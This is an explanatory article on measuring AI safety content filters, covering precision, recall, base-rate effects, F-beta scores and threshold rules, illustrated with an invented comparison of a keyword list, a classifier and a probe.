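# Precision and recall when combining content filters for AI safety

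## What a safety filter decides and how its errors are counted

Developers of large language models use safety filters to keep dangerous material out of training data and to stop dangerous exchanges once a model is in use. A filter here means any rule or model that labels a document, a user's request or a model's answer as harmful or harmless. Every filter misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones. Precision and recall, which come from research on document search, measure these errors. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Developers often run several filters together, which changes both measures.

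### From text to verdict

The simplest filter is a keyword list, which flags any text that contains a listed word or pattern. It takes very little compute but doesn't account for meaning. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, includes an exclusionary remark about disabled children that contains no slur or profanity, so a keyword list would have nothing to match. A fine-tuned classifier might catch such text. Developers make one by further training a language model, usually a small one, on labelled examples until it outputs a score for harm. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are well-known examples, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the benchmark's harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

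Instead of training a filter, a developer can also give a general-purpose model written instructions and ask it whether a text is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, some specialised and some prompted in this way. On content moderation, the best systems of each kind performed about equally well, detecting 93–96% of harmful items, but the specialised systems ran about five times faster.

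A probe is a very small model that takes as input the activations of the model it protects, which are the numbers that model computes internally as it processes text. The protected model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), running a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model took about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

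Many filters produce a score and then convert it into a verdict. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a probe scores each prompt, and the system flags the prompt if its score is above a threshold. The prompted models in the same paper returned a verdict directly, so there was no threshold to adjust. With such a filter, the wording of the instructions partly serves the same purpose as a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, used Llama 3.3 70B to mark documents 1 if they contained knowledge that served as a proxy for biological threats and 0 if they did not. The model was instructed to mark borderline text 1, which tends to favour recall.

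Filters also differ in what they check. Some screen training documents before the model learns from them. In a deployed system, an input filter checks requests and an output filter checks answers. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, has filters judge the reasoning trace as well. An answer can look harmless by itself but be harmful as a reply to a particular question, so Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built an exchange classifier. It assesses the request alone, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, each time together with the request. Even one exchange may not be enough to judge by, because signs of risk can be subtle and appear across several messages, as OpenAI notes of ChatGPT.

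The choice of unit affects every count that follows. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages had explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Even on the same service, the rarity of a filter's target would depend on whether the filter judges users or messages.

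### The four outcomes

A filter's verdict can come out in four ways. A true positive is a harmful item that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags, and a true negative is a harmless item that it lets pass. The measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Recall = true positives / all harmful items. Other names for it are true positive rate, sensitivity and detection rate.
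- Precision = true positives / all flagged items, which medical writers call positive predictive value.
- False positive rate = false positives / all harmless items.
- Refusal rate = all flagged items / all items, when the system blocks whatever the filter flags.
- Prevalence = all harmful items / all items.

The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless items that the filter flags, while one minus precision is the fraction of flagged items that are harmless. The two are easy to confuse because both rise when the filter makes more false alarms. If the false positive rate is 5%, the filter flags one harmless item in twenty, but the fraction of its alarms that are false may be quite different.

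Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its developer is considering three filters. Filter A is a keyword list, B is a fine-tuned classifier, and C is a probe. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Precision | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
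| A, keyword list | 0.95 | 0.05 | 950 | 50 | 49,950 | 0.019 | 5.09% |
| B, classifier | 0.85 | 0.002 | 850 | 150 | 1,998 | 0.30 | 0.28% |
| C, probe | 0.70 | 0.0005 | 700 | 300 | about 500 | 0.58 | 0.12% |

Filter A catches the most harm, but about 98 of every 100 exchanges it flags are harmless. Most of the exchanges filter C flags are harmful, but it misses 300 harmful ones. Which filter is better depends on how serious each kind of error is.

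Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not help in choosing among the filters. A filter that flags nothing is correct about the 999,000 harmless exchanges, which makes it 99.9% accurate. A and B score lower than that, at 95.0% and 99.79%, and C scores only slightly higher, at 99.92%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found the same problem in models that forecast whether an AI agent's next actions will break a safety rule. Most of their data consisted of harmless action records, and the models combined fairly strong accuracy with weak recall of the risky cases.

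The refusal rate has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. Anyone with access to the traffic can measure it without labelling anything, which is probably why developers report it so often. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system refused 0.05% of queries in a month's trial on production traffic. For the previous generation, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a rise in the refusal rate of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. The refusal rate does limit how high the false positive rate can be. Even if every query refused in the month's trial was harmless, the false positive rate could hardly be above 0.05%.

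Counting a filter's errors requires reliable labels. Waibl and colleagues kept only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, which may partly explain why their best detection rates are so much better than those in *Safety-Flag*. Real traffic also includes borderline requests. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge model responses in mental-health conversations agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. They were judging responses, not deciding which messages to flag, but a filter tested against labels of that quality would fairly often appear wrong because of the labels.

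### Why rare harm means low precision

Precision depends on prevalence, and the dependence is easy to derive. Write π for prevalence, R for recall and f for the false positive rate, and let the filter examine N items. Of these, πN are harmful, and the filter flags a share R of them, which gives πRN true positives. The other (1−π)N are harmless, and it flags a share f of those, which gives (1−π)fN false positives. Precision is the true positives divided by everything flagged, and N cancels:

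precision = πR / (πR + (1−π)f)

Filter B's precision is 0.00085 / (0.00085 + 0.001998), or about 0.30. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula from Bayes' theorem.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Dividing true positives by false positives gives the odds that a flagged item is harmful, (R/f) × π/(1−π). The second factor is the odds that an item is harmful before filtering, here 1 to 999. The filter affects the result only through the first factor, the likelihood ratio, which is 19 for A, 425 for B and 1,400 for C. For more than half of the flags to be correct, this ratio has to exceed 999, and only C's does. Most of B's flags are wrong even though it misses half as many harmful exchanges as C.

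| Prevalence | Precision of A | Precision of B | Precision of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 0.019 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Statisticians call this the base-rate effect, and doctors know it from screening for rare diseases. OpenAI makes the same comparison, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that the same share of ChatGPT messages, one in 10,000, contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

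Harmful items are almost never that rare in test sets. The request set in *BELLS-O* has 1,100 harmful items and 300 harmless ones. On that mix, the invented filter A would raise 1,045 correct flags and 15 false ones, a precision of 98.6%, compared with 1.9% on the million exchanges. Waibl and colleagues report detection and false positive rates, which the mix does not distort. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) shows the effect with real models. In one set of results, precision was 28% to 47% when harmful sentences were the minority and 76% to 88% when the two classes were equal in number.

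A correctly calculated precision can still be misleadingly high if it assumes a higher prevalence than the filter will meet in deployment. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue AI agents, compares a rule-based guard with a prompted language model on a test set where 8.1% of the cases are rogue. The rule-based guard has a recall of 86% but a false positive rate of 78%, so its precision is 0.089, barely better than flagging cases at random. The prompted model has a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a precision of 0.60. The paper presents this as precision at realistic base rates, but whether 8.1% is realistic depends on the deployment. At the 0.1% prevalence in the running example, the same model's precision would be under 0.02.

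Brabec and colleagues offer a simple remedy, which is to measure R and f on any convenient mix and then put the real prevalence into the formula. This works because R and f are each computed within one class, but the test set still needs enough items of both classes. HarmBench, a widely used collection of prompts, contains only harmful ones, so *ExpGuard* (2026) leaves the false positive rate on it undefined. Even 300 harmless items are few, because one false alarm among them gives a false positive rate of 0.33%, which is higher than that of B or C.

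The remedy assumes that the harmless items in the test resemble those in deployment, and this assumption seems to matter in practice. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.09% of harmless security questions that look like attacks. So f is an average over a particular population of users. If such questions made up 1% of harmless traffic, f would be 0.44%. If they made up 10%, as they might on a service for security engineers, f would be about 1.7%, and precision would fall even though neither the filter nor the amount of harm had changed.

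### Two curves from one set of scores

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term operating point for a filter's true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold. The invented filters so far have had one operating point each, but a filter that gives scores has one at each threshold, and two standard plots show the full range.

When the threshold is above the highest score among the million exchanges, the filter flags nothing. As the threshold falls, each harmful exchange it passes raises recall by one thousandth, and each harmless one raises the false positive rate by about one millionth. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots recall against the false positive rate and climbs from the bottom left corner to the top right. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. It can rise or fall as the threshold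 drops, because the next exchange flagged may be harmful or harmless. It ends where the filter flags everything, with recall at 1 and precision equal to the prevalence, which is 0.1% for the million exchanges. *Limitations of ROC on Imbalanced Data* (2020) examines risk scores for patients with heart pumps, and its precision-recall curve ends at a precision of 8%, the share of patients who had died within 90 days.

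When harm is rare, the ROC and precision-recall plots give very different impressions of the same filter. At B's operating point, the filter flags 850 harmful exchanges and 1,998 harmless ones. On the ROC plot, those 1,998 false positives take up only 0.2% of the width, so the curve appears to run straight up the left-hand edge, as a perfect filter's would. On the precision-recall plot, they reduce precision to 0.30. A, B and C all lie in the leftmost twentieth of the ROC plot and look close together, but their precisions are 0.019, 0.30 and 0.58.

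The ROC curve does not change with the ratio of harmful to harmless items, because each of its axes is a share within one class. The precision-recall curve does change with this ratio, as *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains. Brabec and colleagues draw two quite different precision-recall curves from a single ROC curve, one for a ratio of 1 harmful item to 10 harmless and one for 1 to 100. Single scores built on precision, such as F-beta, also change with this ratio.

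Writers disagree about whether to prefer precision-recall or ROC curves. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) favours precision-recall when a person with limited time must handle the alerts, because a ROC curve alone doesn't show the chance that an alert is correct. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) finds it somewhat surprising that people still recommend precision-recall curves for rare classes, since the curve misrepresents the real population whenever the testers chose the proportion of positives themselves. Both complaints are fair, and both support measuring the far left of the ROC curve carefully, then converting it to precision at a prevalence estimated from actual traffic.

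Published results often give neither curve, only the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This area does not depend on a threshold, and Brabec and colleagues point out that parts of the curve with false positive rates too high for practical use can dominate it. Outside AI, the major studies validating risk scores for defendants awaiting trial also typically report the area and rarely the precision at the thresholds in use, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026). Some commercial filters return no probability scores. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that testers cannot compute the area under the precision-recall curve for these filters, and outsiders can measure them only at the one operating point the vendor has chosen.

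## The F-beta score and what a choice of beta implies

Of the three invented filters, A has the best recall and C the best precision, so a developer who can use only one must weigh recall against precision. The usual way to do this is with the F-beta score, which combines the two into a single number. Its parameter, beta (β), sets how much recall counts relative to precision.

The F-beta score comes from research on document search. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace it to van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*, which defined a measure of effectiveness called E. F-beta is 1 − E. The organisers of a 1992 conference on extracting information from text apparently took the letter F by accident from a different function in the same book.

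### The formula

F-beta is a weighted harmonic mean. To calculate it, take the reciprocals of precision P and recall R, average them with weights 1/(1+β²) and β²/(1+β²), and take the reciprocal of the result:

Fβ = (1+β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall have equal weight and the score is F1 = 2PR/(P+R). With β = 0, the score equals precision, and it approaches recall as β grows. The most common choices besides F1 are F2, which gives more weight to recall, and F0.5, which gives more weight to precision.

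The same score can be written in counts. Let TP, FP and FN stand for true positives, false positives and false negatives. Then 1/P is (TP+FP)/TP and 1/R is (TP+FN)/TP, and substituting these gives

Fβ = (1+β²)TP / ((1+β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

Each missed item has β² times the weight of a false alarm in the denominator. Under F2, however, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm only for a perfect filter.

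F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. Filter A's recall of 0.95 and precision of 0.019 have an ordinary average of 0.48, but its F1 is 0.04. When harm is rare, a filter that flags nearly everything therefore has a low F1.

For a real guard, the choice of β can move the score by several points. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 80.0% for Llama Guard 3. These give an F1 of 87%, an F0.5 of about 92% and an F2 of about 83%. A guard with the precision and recall swapped would have the same F1 but an F2 of about 92%.

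### What "beta times as important" means

Van Rijsbergen described his measure as suited to a user "who attaches β times as much importance to recall as precision". Importance has a technical meaning here, which concerns small improvements. Suppose a developer could raise either recall or precision by one hundredth. Beta is the ratio of recall to precision at which the two improvements would raise the score equally. The derivatives are

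∂F/∂R = (1+β²)β²P² / (β²P + R)²

∂F/∂P = (1+β²)R² / (β²P + R)²

and they are equal when R/P = β. With β = 2, for example, the two improvements are worth the same to a filter with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4.

Away from that ratio, "twice as important" is misleading. Dividing the derivative of F-beta with respect to recall by its derivative with respect to precision shows that a small gain in recall is worth β²(P/R)² times as much as an equal gain in precision. When precision and recall are equal, F2 therefore makes a gain in recall worth four times as much. When recall is well above precision, the preference can reverse. Filter B has a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.30, so under F2 a small gain in recall is worth only about half as much as the same gain in precision. A developer who chose F2 to favour recall would then have more reason to work on precision when tuning B to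 raise its score. The two gains would be worth the same if β were about 2.8 for B and 51 for A.

Van Rijsbergen wanted the trade to shift this way. He assumed that someone searching for documents might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall but would refuse to do so again. The harmonic mean fits that assumption, but Christen and colleagues point out that the geometric mean does too, and they conclude that the choice of the harmonic mean looks arbitrary.

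### The price of one more catch

The count form also gives an exchange rate in whole items, which are easier to picture than hundredths of precision. The rate is the number of extra false positives that would cancel the score's gain from catching one more harmful item.

The total number of harmful items is fixed, so one more true positive means one fewer false negative. The numerator rises by 1+β². The denominator rises by 1, because it gains 1+β² and loses β². For the score to stay at F, the denominator would have to rise by (1+β²)/F in total, and extra false positives have to supply everything beyond that 1. The price of a catch, in false positives, is therefore

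(1+β² − F) / F

With β = 2, catching one more harmful item offsets 5.25 extra false positives when F is 0.8 and about 15.7 when F is 0.3. With β = 1, it offsets 1.5 and about 5.7. The minimum is β², reached when F is 1, which is why the count form suggests a ratio of four for F2.

The number of extra false alarms that would cancel the F-beta gain from one more correct flag is FP/TP + β²/R, so it depends on the filter's current performance. The first term is the number of false alarms the filter already raises for each correct flag. At a given recall, the higher this ratio is, the more false alarms the filter can add per extra correct flag without lowering its score. Under F2, the number is about 6 for filter C, 7 for B and 57 for A.

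This is hard to justify for a safety filter, because a missed request for help with a weapon does the same damage whichever filter missed it, and a wrongly blocked user is equally inconvenienced. A developer could reasonably hold that one catch is worth 7 false alarms, or 57, but should base that number on the consequences of each error.

Replacing one filter with another that catches more raises F-beta only if the false alarms added per extra catch stay below a limit, which depends on β and the first filter's performance. Replacing C with B catches 150 more harmful exchanges and adds about 1,500 false alarms, or 10 per extra catch. That is above the limit for F2 at C's level of performance, so C has the higher F2. Replacing B with A adds about 480 false alarms per extra catch, so A would have the higher F-beta only if β were very large.

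### How prevalence changes the ranking

On the million exchanges, of which 0.1% are harmful, C has the highest F-beta for any β below about 2.55. B has the highest from there to about 20, and A has the highest above that. The table also gives scores for a balanced test set, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, and for a trivial filter that flags everything.

| Filter | F1 at 0.1% | F2 at 0.1% | F5 at 0.1% | F25 at 0.1% | F1, balanced | F2, balanced |
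|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, keyword list | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B, classifier | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| C, probe | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Flag everything | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

On the balanced set, F1 and F2 both rank the filters A, B, C. At 0.1% prevalence, both rank them C, B, A. The order reverses because of the base-rate effect: precision falls as harm becomes rarer, and it falls furthest for A, which has the highest false positive rate.

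A modest error in the estimated prevalence can change which option scores highest. Under F2, C scores highest when fewer than about 0.16% of exchanges are harmful, B from there to about 9%, and A above 9%. A developer who estimated prevalence at 0.1% when it was 0.2% would choose C, even though B had the higher score.

The last row of the table, for a filter that flags everything, is a useful check on any published F score. Such a filter has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its score is (1+β²)π / (1+β²π). Christen and colleagues give its F1 as two thirds on a balanced set and one third when 20% of items are positive. Its F2 on a balanced set is 0.83, which is higher than filter C's, but that would be a poor reason to block all traffic. The scores are higher still when most test items are harmful. On the mostly harmful request set in *BELLS-O*, flagging everything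 would give an F1 of 0.88 and an F2 of 0.95. That F1 is slightly above the 0.87 for Llama Guard 3, although the two come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

An F score alone is little guide to how a filter will perform in deployment, and recalculating it for real traffic requires the false positive rate. The table that gives Llama Guard 3's precision and recall leaves its false positive rate blank, so a reader would have to know what share of that test set was harmful to calculate it.

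### Criticisms and replies

The F-beta formula leaves out true negatives. This made sense for document search, where there may be too many correctly excluded documents to count. Christen and colleagues argue that F-beta suits a classification problem only when one class is of no interest. They say it doesn't suit cancer screening, for example, because healthy patients also care about being classified correctly. Harmless users of a chatbot care about this too.

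F-beta's omission of true negatives matters less when filters are compared on the same traffic, because the number of harmless items is fixed and the true negatives can be worked out from the false positives, which the formula counts. It matters more when results come from different test sets. Filter B's 850 catches, 150 misses and 1,998 false alarms give the same F-beta whether there were 999,000 harmless exchanges or 4,000, but its false positive rate would be 0.2% in the first case and 50% in the second.

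A single score also does not show which errors a filter makes. In their review, Christen and colleagues construct three sets of results for 1,000 items, 300 of them positive, and all three have an F1 of 0.769. If these were results from three content filters, the first would miss 50 harmful items and raise 100 false alarms, the second would miss 105 and raise 12, and the third would miss 20 and raise 148. Their F2 scores differ, at 0.81, 0.69 and 0.86 respectively. Because any single number still leaves out some information, they recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F.

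A more fundamental criticism concerns the weights. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, studied programs that decide whether two database records refer to the same person or thing. They showed that F1 can be rewritten as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = pR + (1−p)P, where p = P/(P+R)

The weight on recall, p, depends on the precision and recall of the method being evaluated. Christen and colleagues extend this to any β, where the weight on recall is β² times the number of harmful items, divided by that same quantity plus the number of flagged items. Under F2, recall has a weight of 77% for filter C, 58% for B and 7% for A. Filter A has the best recall, but its recall gets the least weight because it flags so many items. Christen and colleagues compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler, and say nobody would call recall twice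 as important as precision for one type of classifier but half as important for another.

One reply is that the weights in the harmonic mean, 1/(1+β²) and β²/(1+β²), are the same for every filter, and the varying weights appear only when the formula is rearranged into an arithmetic mean. Van Rijsbergen's assumption also requires the trade between precision and recall to change as they change. But the exchange rate in false alarms also varies from filter to filter, and that variation doesn't depend on the rearrangement. Whether it is a flaw depends on what the user wants. Someone reading search results may well lose patience as irrelevant ones accumulate, but for a filter that blocks exchanges automatically, the thousandth mistaken refusal probably matters about as much as the first.

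Hand and Christen propose adjusting the thresholds so that every method flags the same number of items, which gives them all the same weights. Oddly, the choice of β cannot affect which filter scores higher in a comparison they would consider fair. If two filters flag the same number of items out of the same traffic, the one with more true positives has higher precision and recall, and therefore a higher F-beta for every β above zero.

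Critics also object that recall and precision each estimate a probability, but F-beta, their weighted harmonic mean, does not. Christen and colleagues liken it to a grade point average, which is useful as a summary but doesn't measure a property of anything. They cite Powers, a long-standing critic of the score, who considers it nonsensical to average F scores across datasets. Filter A's F1 is 0.95 on the balanced set and 0.04 on the million exchanges, and the average, about 0.49, doesn't describe its performance on either. The review offers F* as an interpretable alternative, equal to F1/(2−F1), or TP/(TP+FP+FN). Among items that are harmful or flagged, F* is the share that are both. It is 47% for filter C, 28% for B and 2% for A. Because F* always ranks filters in the same order as F1, it doesn't address the other objections.

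### Rival measures

The most direct alternative is expected cost. A developer decides how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, multiplies the misses by that number, and adds the false alarms. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the total over the million exchanges is about 17,000 for filter B, 30,500 for C and 55,000 for A. B has the lowest total as long as one miss is as bad as about 10 to 480 false alarms. C has the lowest total below that range, and A above it.

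Those are the same exchange rates at which the filter with the highest F-beta changes from C to B (β = 2.55) and from B to A (β = 20). Expected cost and F-beta can therefore lead to the same choices, but only expected cost applies the same exchange rate to every filter. F2 favours recall only weakly when harm is rare. For one extra catch to be worth 100 false alarms, β would have to be about 9 for filter B, 8 for C and 7 for A.

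To use expected cost, someone has to decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Hand and Christen report that doctors find it very difficult to balance a missed disease against a false diagnosis, and that the choice is hard even in finance, where both errors have a monetary cost. A conventional β doesn't really spare people this choice, because any β implies a ratio, and that ratio changes with the filter and the prevalence. A rough range for the ratio is more informative than a conventional β. A developer who can say only that a miss is between 20 and 300 times as bad as a false alarm already knows enough to choose B.

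Some measures that appear neutral also imply a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of formal guarantees for guard models, sets one of its thresholds with the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Powers recommends the same quantity under the name informedness. It is 0.90 for filter A, 0.85 for B and 0.70 for C, and it does not change with prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, however, there are 999 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, so one miss lowers the index as much as 999 false alarms. Ranking filters by the index therefore treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm at that prevalence, but as equally bad on a balanced set.

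A developer can also set a limit on one error and minimise the other. Christen and colleagues mention minimising the share of positives missed while misclassifying no more than, say, 5% of negatives. Under a 5% limit, which filter A just meets, A is the best choice with a recall of 0.95, although it would stop nearly 50,000 harmless exchanges in a million. B is best under a 0.5% limit, and C under a 0.1% limit. The result doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless exchanges in the test set, and the limit has an obvious meaning for users. But this method doesn't reward a filter for staying well below the limit. Under the 0.5% limit, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.49% and a recall of 0.86 would beat B, even though it would raise more than twice as many false alarms to catch ten more of every thousand harmful exchanges.

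In their guidance on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) discuss F-beta but expect safety requirements to set a minimum for both precision and recall. Acceptable filters then fall in the top right corner of the precision-recall plot. Their guidance leaves open whether this region should be a box or should allow some trade-off between the two measures. With a box, a filter that falls just short on recall fails however precise it is, which is sometimes the purpose of a safety requirement. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, applies a milder rule of this type. It highlights the best false positive rates only among guards that catch at least half of the harmful items, because a guard that flags almost nothing also has a very low false positive rate.

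The area under the precision-recall curve is useful before anyone has chosen a threshold, though like F-beta it changes with prevalence. It also requires scores, which many guards don't provide. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of adapting guard models to a local language context, had to construct them from the probability that the guard assigned to the first token of its verdict. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tests commercial services as well, omitted the measure.

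Christen and colleagues criticize the area under the ROC curve more harshly. They say it effectively averages performance over a set of thresholds weighted differently for each classifier, and that nobody should use it to compare classifiers. They consider it an open question whether the area under the precision-recall curve has the same defect. When no threshold is available, they recommend either showing the whole precision-recall curve or using the H-measure, which also averages over thresholds but is designed to avoid weighting them differently for each classifier.

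### Choosing beta in practice

Most developers of guard models report F1 and do not choose a β. *Poly-Guard* and *BabelSafe* list recall, the false positive rate and F1 as their main metrics, and describe F1 as a balanced view of safety and permissiveness. *TWGuard* also reports precision, and includes the false positive rate because, in its developers' experience, false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs. *TRACE* calls F1 a reliable indicator of whether a guard's judgements are correct. None of the four includes F2 or F0.5 among these metrics.

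Equal weighting is a strange default for a safety filter, since few people would claim that misses and false alarms matter equally. It seems to survive mainly through habit. Christen and colleagues found that many papers give no reason for using the F-measure, or say only that it is common in their field. The false positive rate reported beside an F1 score is often more informative. *Exstill* (2026), a paper by developers of guard models, compares guards on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks. By the developers' own measurements, one of their guards came within a point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B at detecting harm but flagged less than half as much harmless content. When nearly all traffic is harmless, halving the false positive rate at the same recall can almost double precision.

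Pierard, Deliege and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) prove in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* that as β increases, the F-beta ranking moves from the precision ranking to the recall ranking along a shortest path, so no pair swaps places more than once. At 0.1% prevalence, the invented filters rank C, B, A by precision. B overtakes C at a β of 2.55, A overtakes C at about 11.7, and A overtakes B at about 20, which produces the recall order of A, B, C.

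Pierard and colleagues give a formula for the β whose ranking is the best compromise between the precision and recall rankings, and find that F1 is usually far from it. For the invented filters, F1 and F2 both give the same ranking as precision, so neither is a compromise. A β of 5 or 15 would come closer. However, the formula solves a different problem from the one a developer faces. The best compromise depends on which filters are compared, so adding a fourth could change the recommended β even though a missed exchange would do the same harm as before.

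Another approach is to try several values and compare the results. Lautenschlager, Hengchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Non-recorded Word Senses in English and Swedish*, did this for a system that finds words used in senses that a dictionary doesn't record. They favoured precision because they thought a small, reliable list would be more useful for maintaining dictionaries than a long, unreliable one. They tuned the system with β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, compared the precision and recall for each, checked the predictions by hand, and settled on 0.3. At 0.1, almost any loss of recall was acceptable in return for precision, and the system discarded too many correct finds.

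Lautenschlager and colleagues chose a β of 0.3 by judging actual finds and omissions, which makes their reasons easy to follow, but their later results show the risk of doing this on an artificial mix. Real examples of missing senses were scarce, so for tuning the team hid some dictionary senses to create more. In one round of tests on English, a model very similar to the one they selected reached an average precision of 72%. When they ran the selected English model on new text, human annotators confirmed only 14% of the finds they checked, compared with 9.5% in a random sample. The Swedish system did much better, at 65% compared with 17%. The team attributes part of the problem to faulty detection of the words themselves, but the lower prevalence of missing senses in real English text probably contributed too. A safety team that picked β by inspecting results on a balanced test set would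 run the same risk, and could reduce it by inspecting the misses and false alarms expected at the prevalence of its own traffic.

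## Setting a threshold and checking what it achieves

A filter that gives scores has many operating points, and its developer chooses one by setting the threshold. F-beta, expected cost and a limit on false positives can guide this choice, just as they can guide the choice between finished filters. F-beta and expected cost give simple formulas for the threshold, but only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the items scored 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for other scores.

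### Three rules for the threshold

To maximise F-beta, a developer can flag items in order of score, highest first, and stop when the next one would lower F-beta. Let H be the number of harmful items and K the number flagged so far. The count form of F-beta is then

Fβ = (1+β²)TP / (β²H + K)

Flagging one more item, with score s, adds 1 to K and an average of s to TP. The numerator grows by (1+β²)s and the denominator by 1, so Fβ rises only if (1+β²)s is greater than its current value. At the stopping point the two are equal, and Fβ has reached its maximum, Fmax. The developer should therefore flag every item with a score above

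Fmax / (1+β²)

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved this for F1, where the threshold is half the best attainable score and so never exceeds 0.5. *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* (Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues) derived the general formula as one case of a result that covers many measures. If 0.62 is the best F2 that filter B can reach, its threshold should be 0.62/5, or about 0.12. An item at that threshold has odds of about 1 to 7 of being harmful, which matches B's exchange rate under F2 of 7 false alarms per extra catch.

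The threshold depends on Fmax, which depends on all the other items in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in its batch, maximising F1 means flagging the item. If the batch is large and every other item has a probability of 0.5, Fmax is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the item is not flagged. A content filter tuned this way could block a request one month and allow the same request the next, only because other people's requests had changed.

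An uninformative filter gives every item the same score, and Lipton and colleagues prove that it maximises expected F1 by flagging everything. They examined the consequences for a system that assigns 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. If a rare label loses the features that predict it, tuning for the average F1 across labels makes the system assign that label often. A guard with a separate score for each category of harm could fail in the same way on a category it cannot detect.

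Developers don't know Fmax in advance, so they search for the best threshold on labelled data. Koyejo and colleagues split the data, fit the probabilities on one part and try thresholds on the other. According to *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015), searching on n items instead of the whole population lowers the final score by at most on the order of √(log n / n). On a synthetic dataset with a rare class, *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports that tuning thresholds raised the best F1 from 58.0% to 67.5%, the highest possible. One type of model still reached only 56.5%, because it ranked the items badly and changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

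The rule for minimising cost is simpler. Let a false positive cost c_FP and a false negative c_FN, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging an item with score s has an expected cost of (1−s)c_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of s·c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when s is above

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this rule for two classes. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01. If a developer can only narrow the ratio to between 20 and 300, the threshold is between 0.048 and 0.003. At such low thresholds the filter flags many items that are probably harmless, which can be the right decision. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The bank loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent, so its threshold should fall as the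 amount rises. A safety filter could likewise use a lower threshold for weapons than for insults.

The F-beta rule is the cost rule with c_FP = Fmax and c_FN = 1+β²−Fmax. The ratio c_FN/c_FP is the largest number of extra false positives worth accepting for one more catch under F-beta, and it changes with the filter's performance. Both rules choose a threshold for one filter in isolation, which may not be the best threshold when that filter is part of a system with several.

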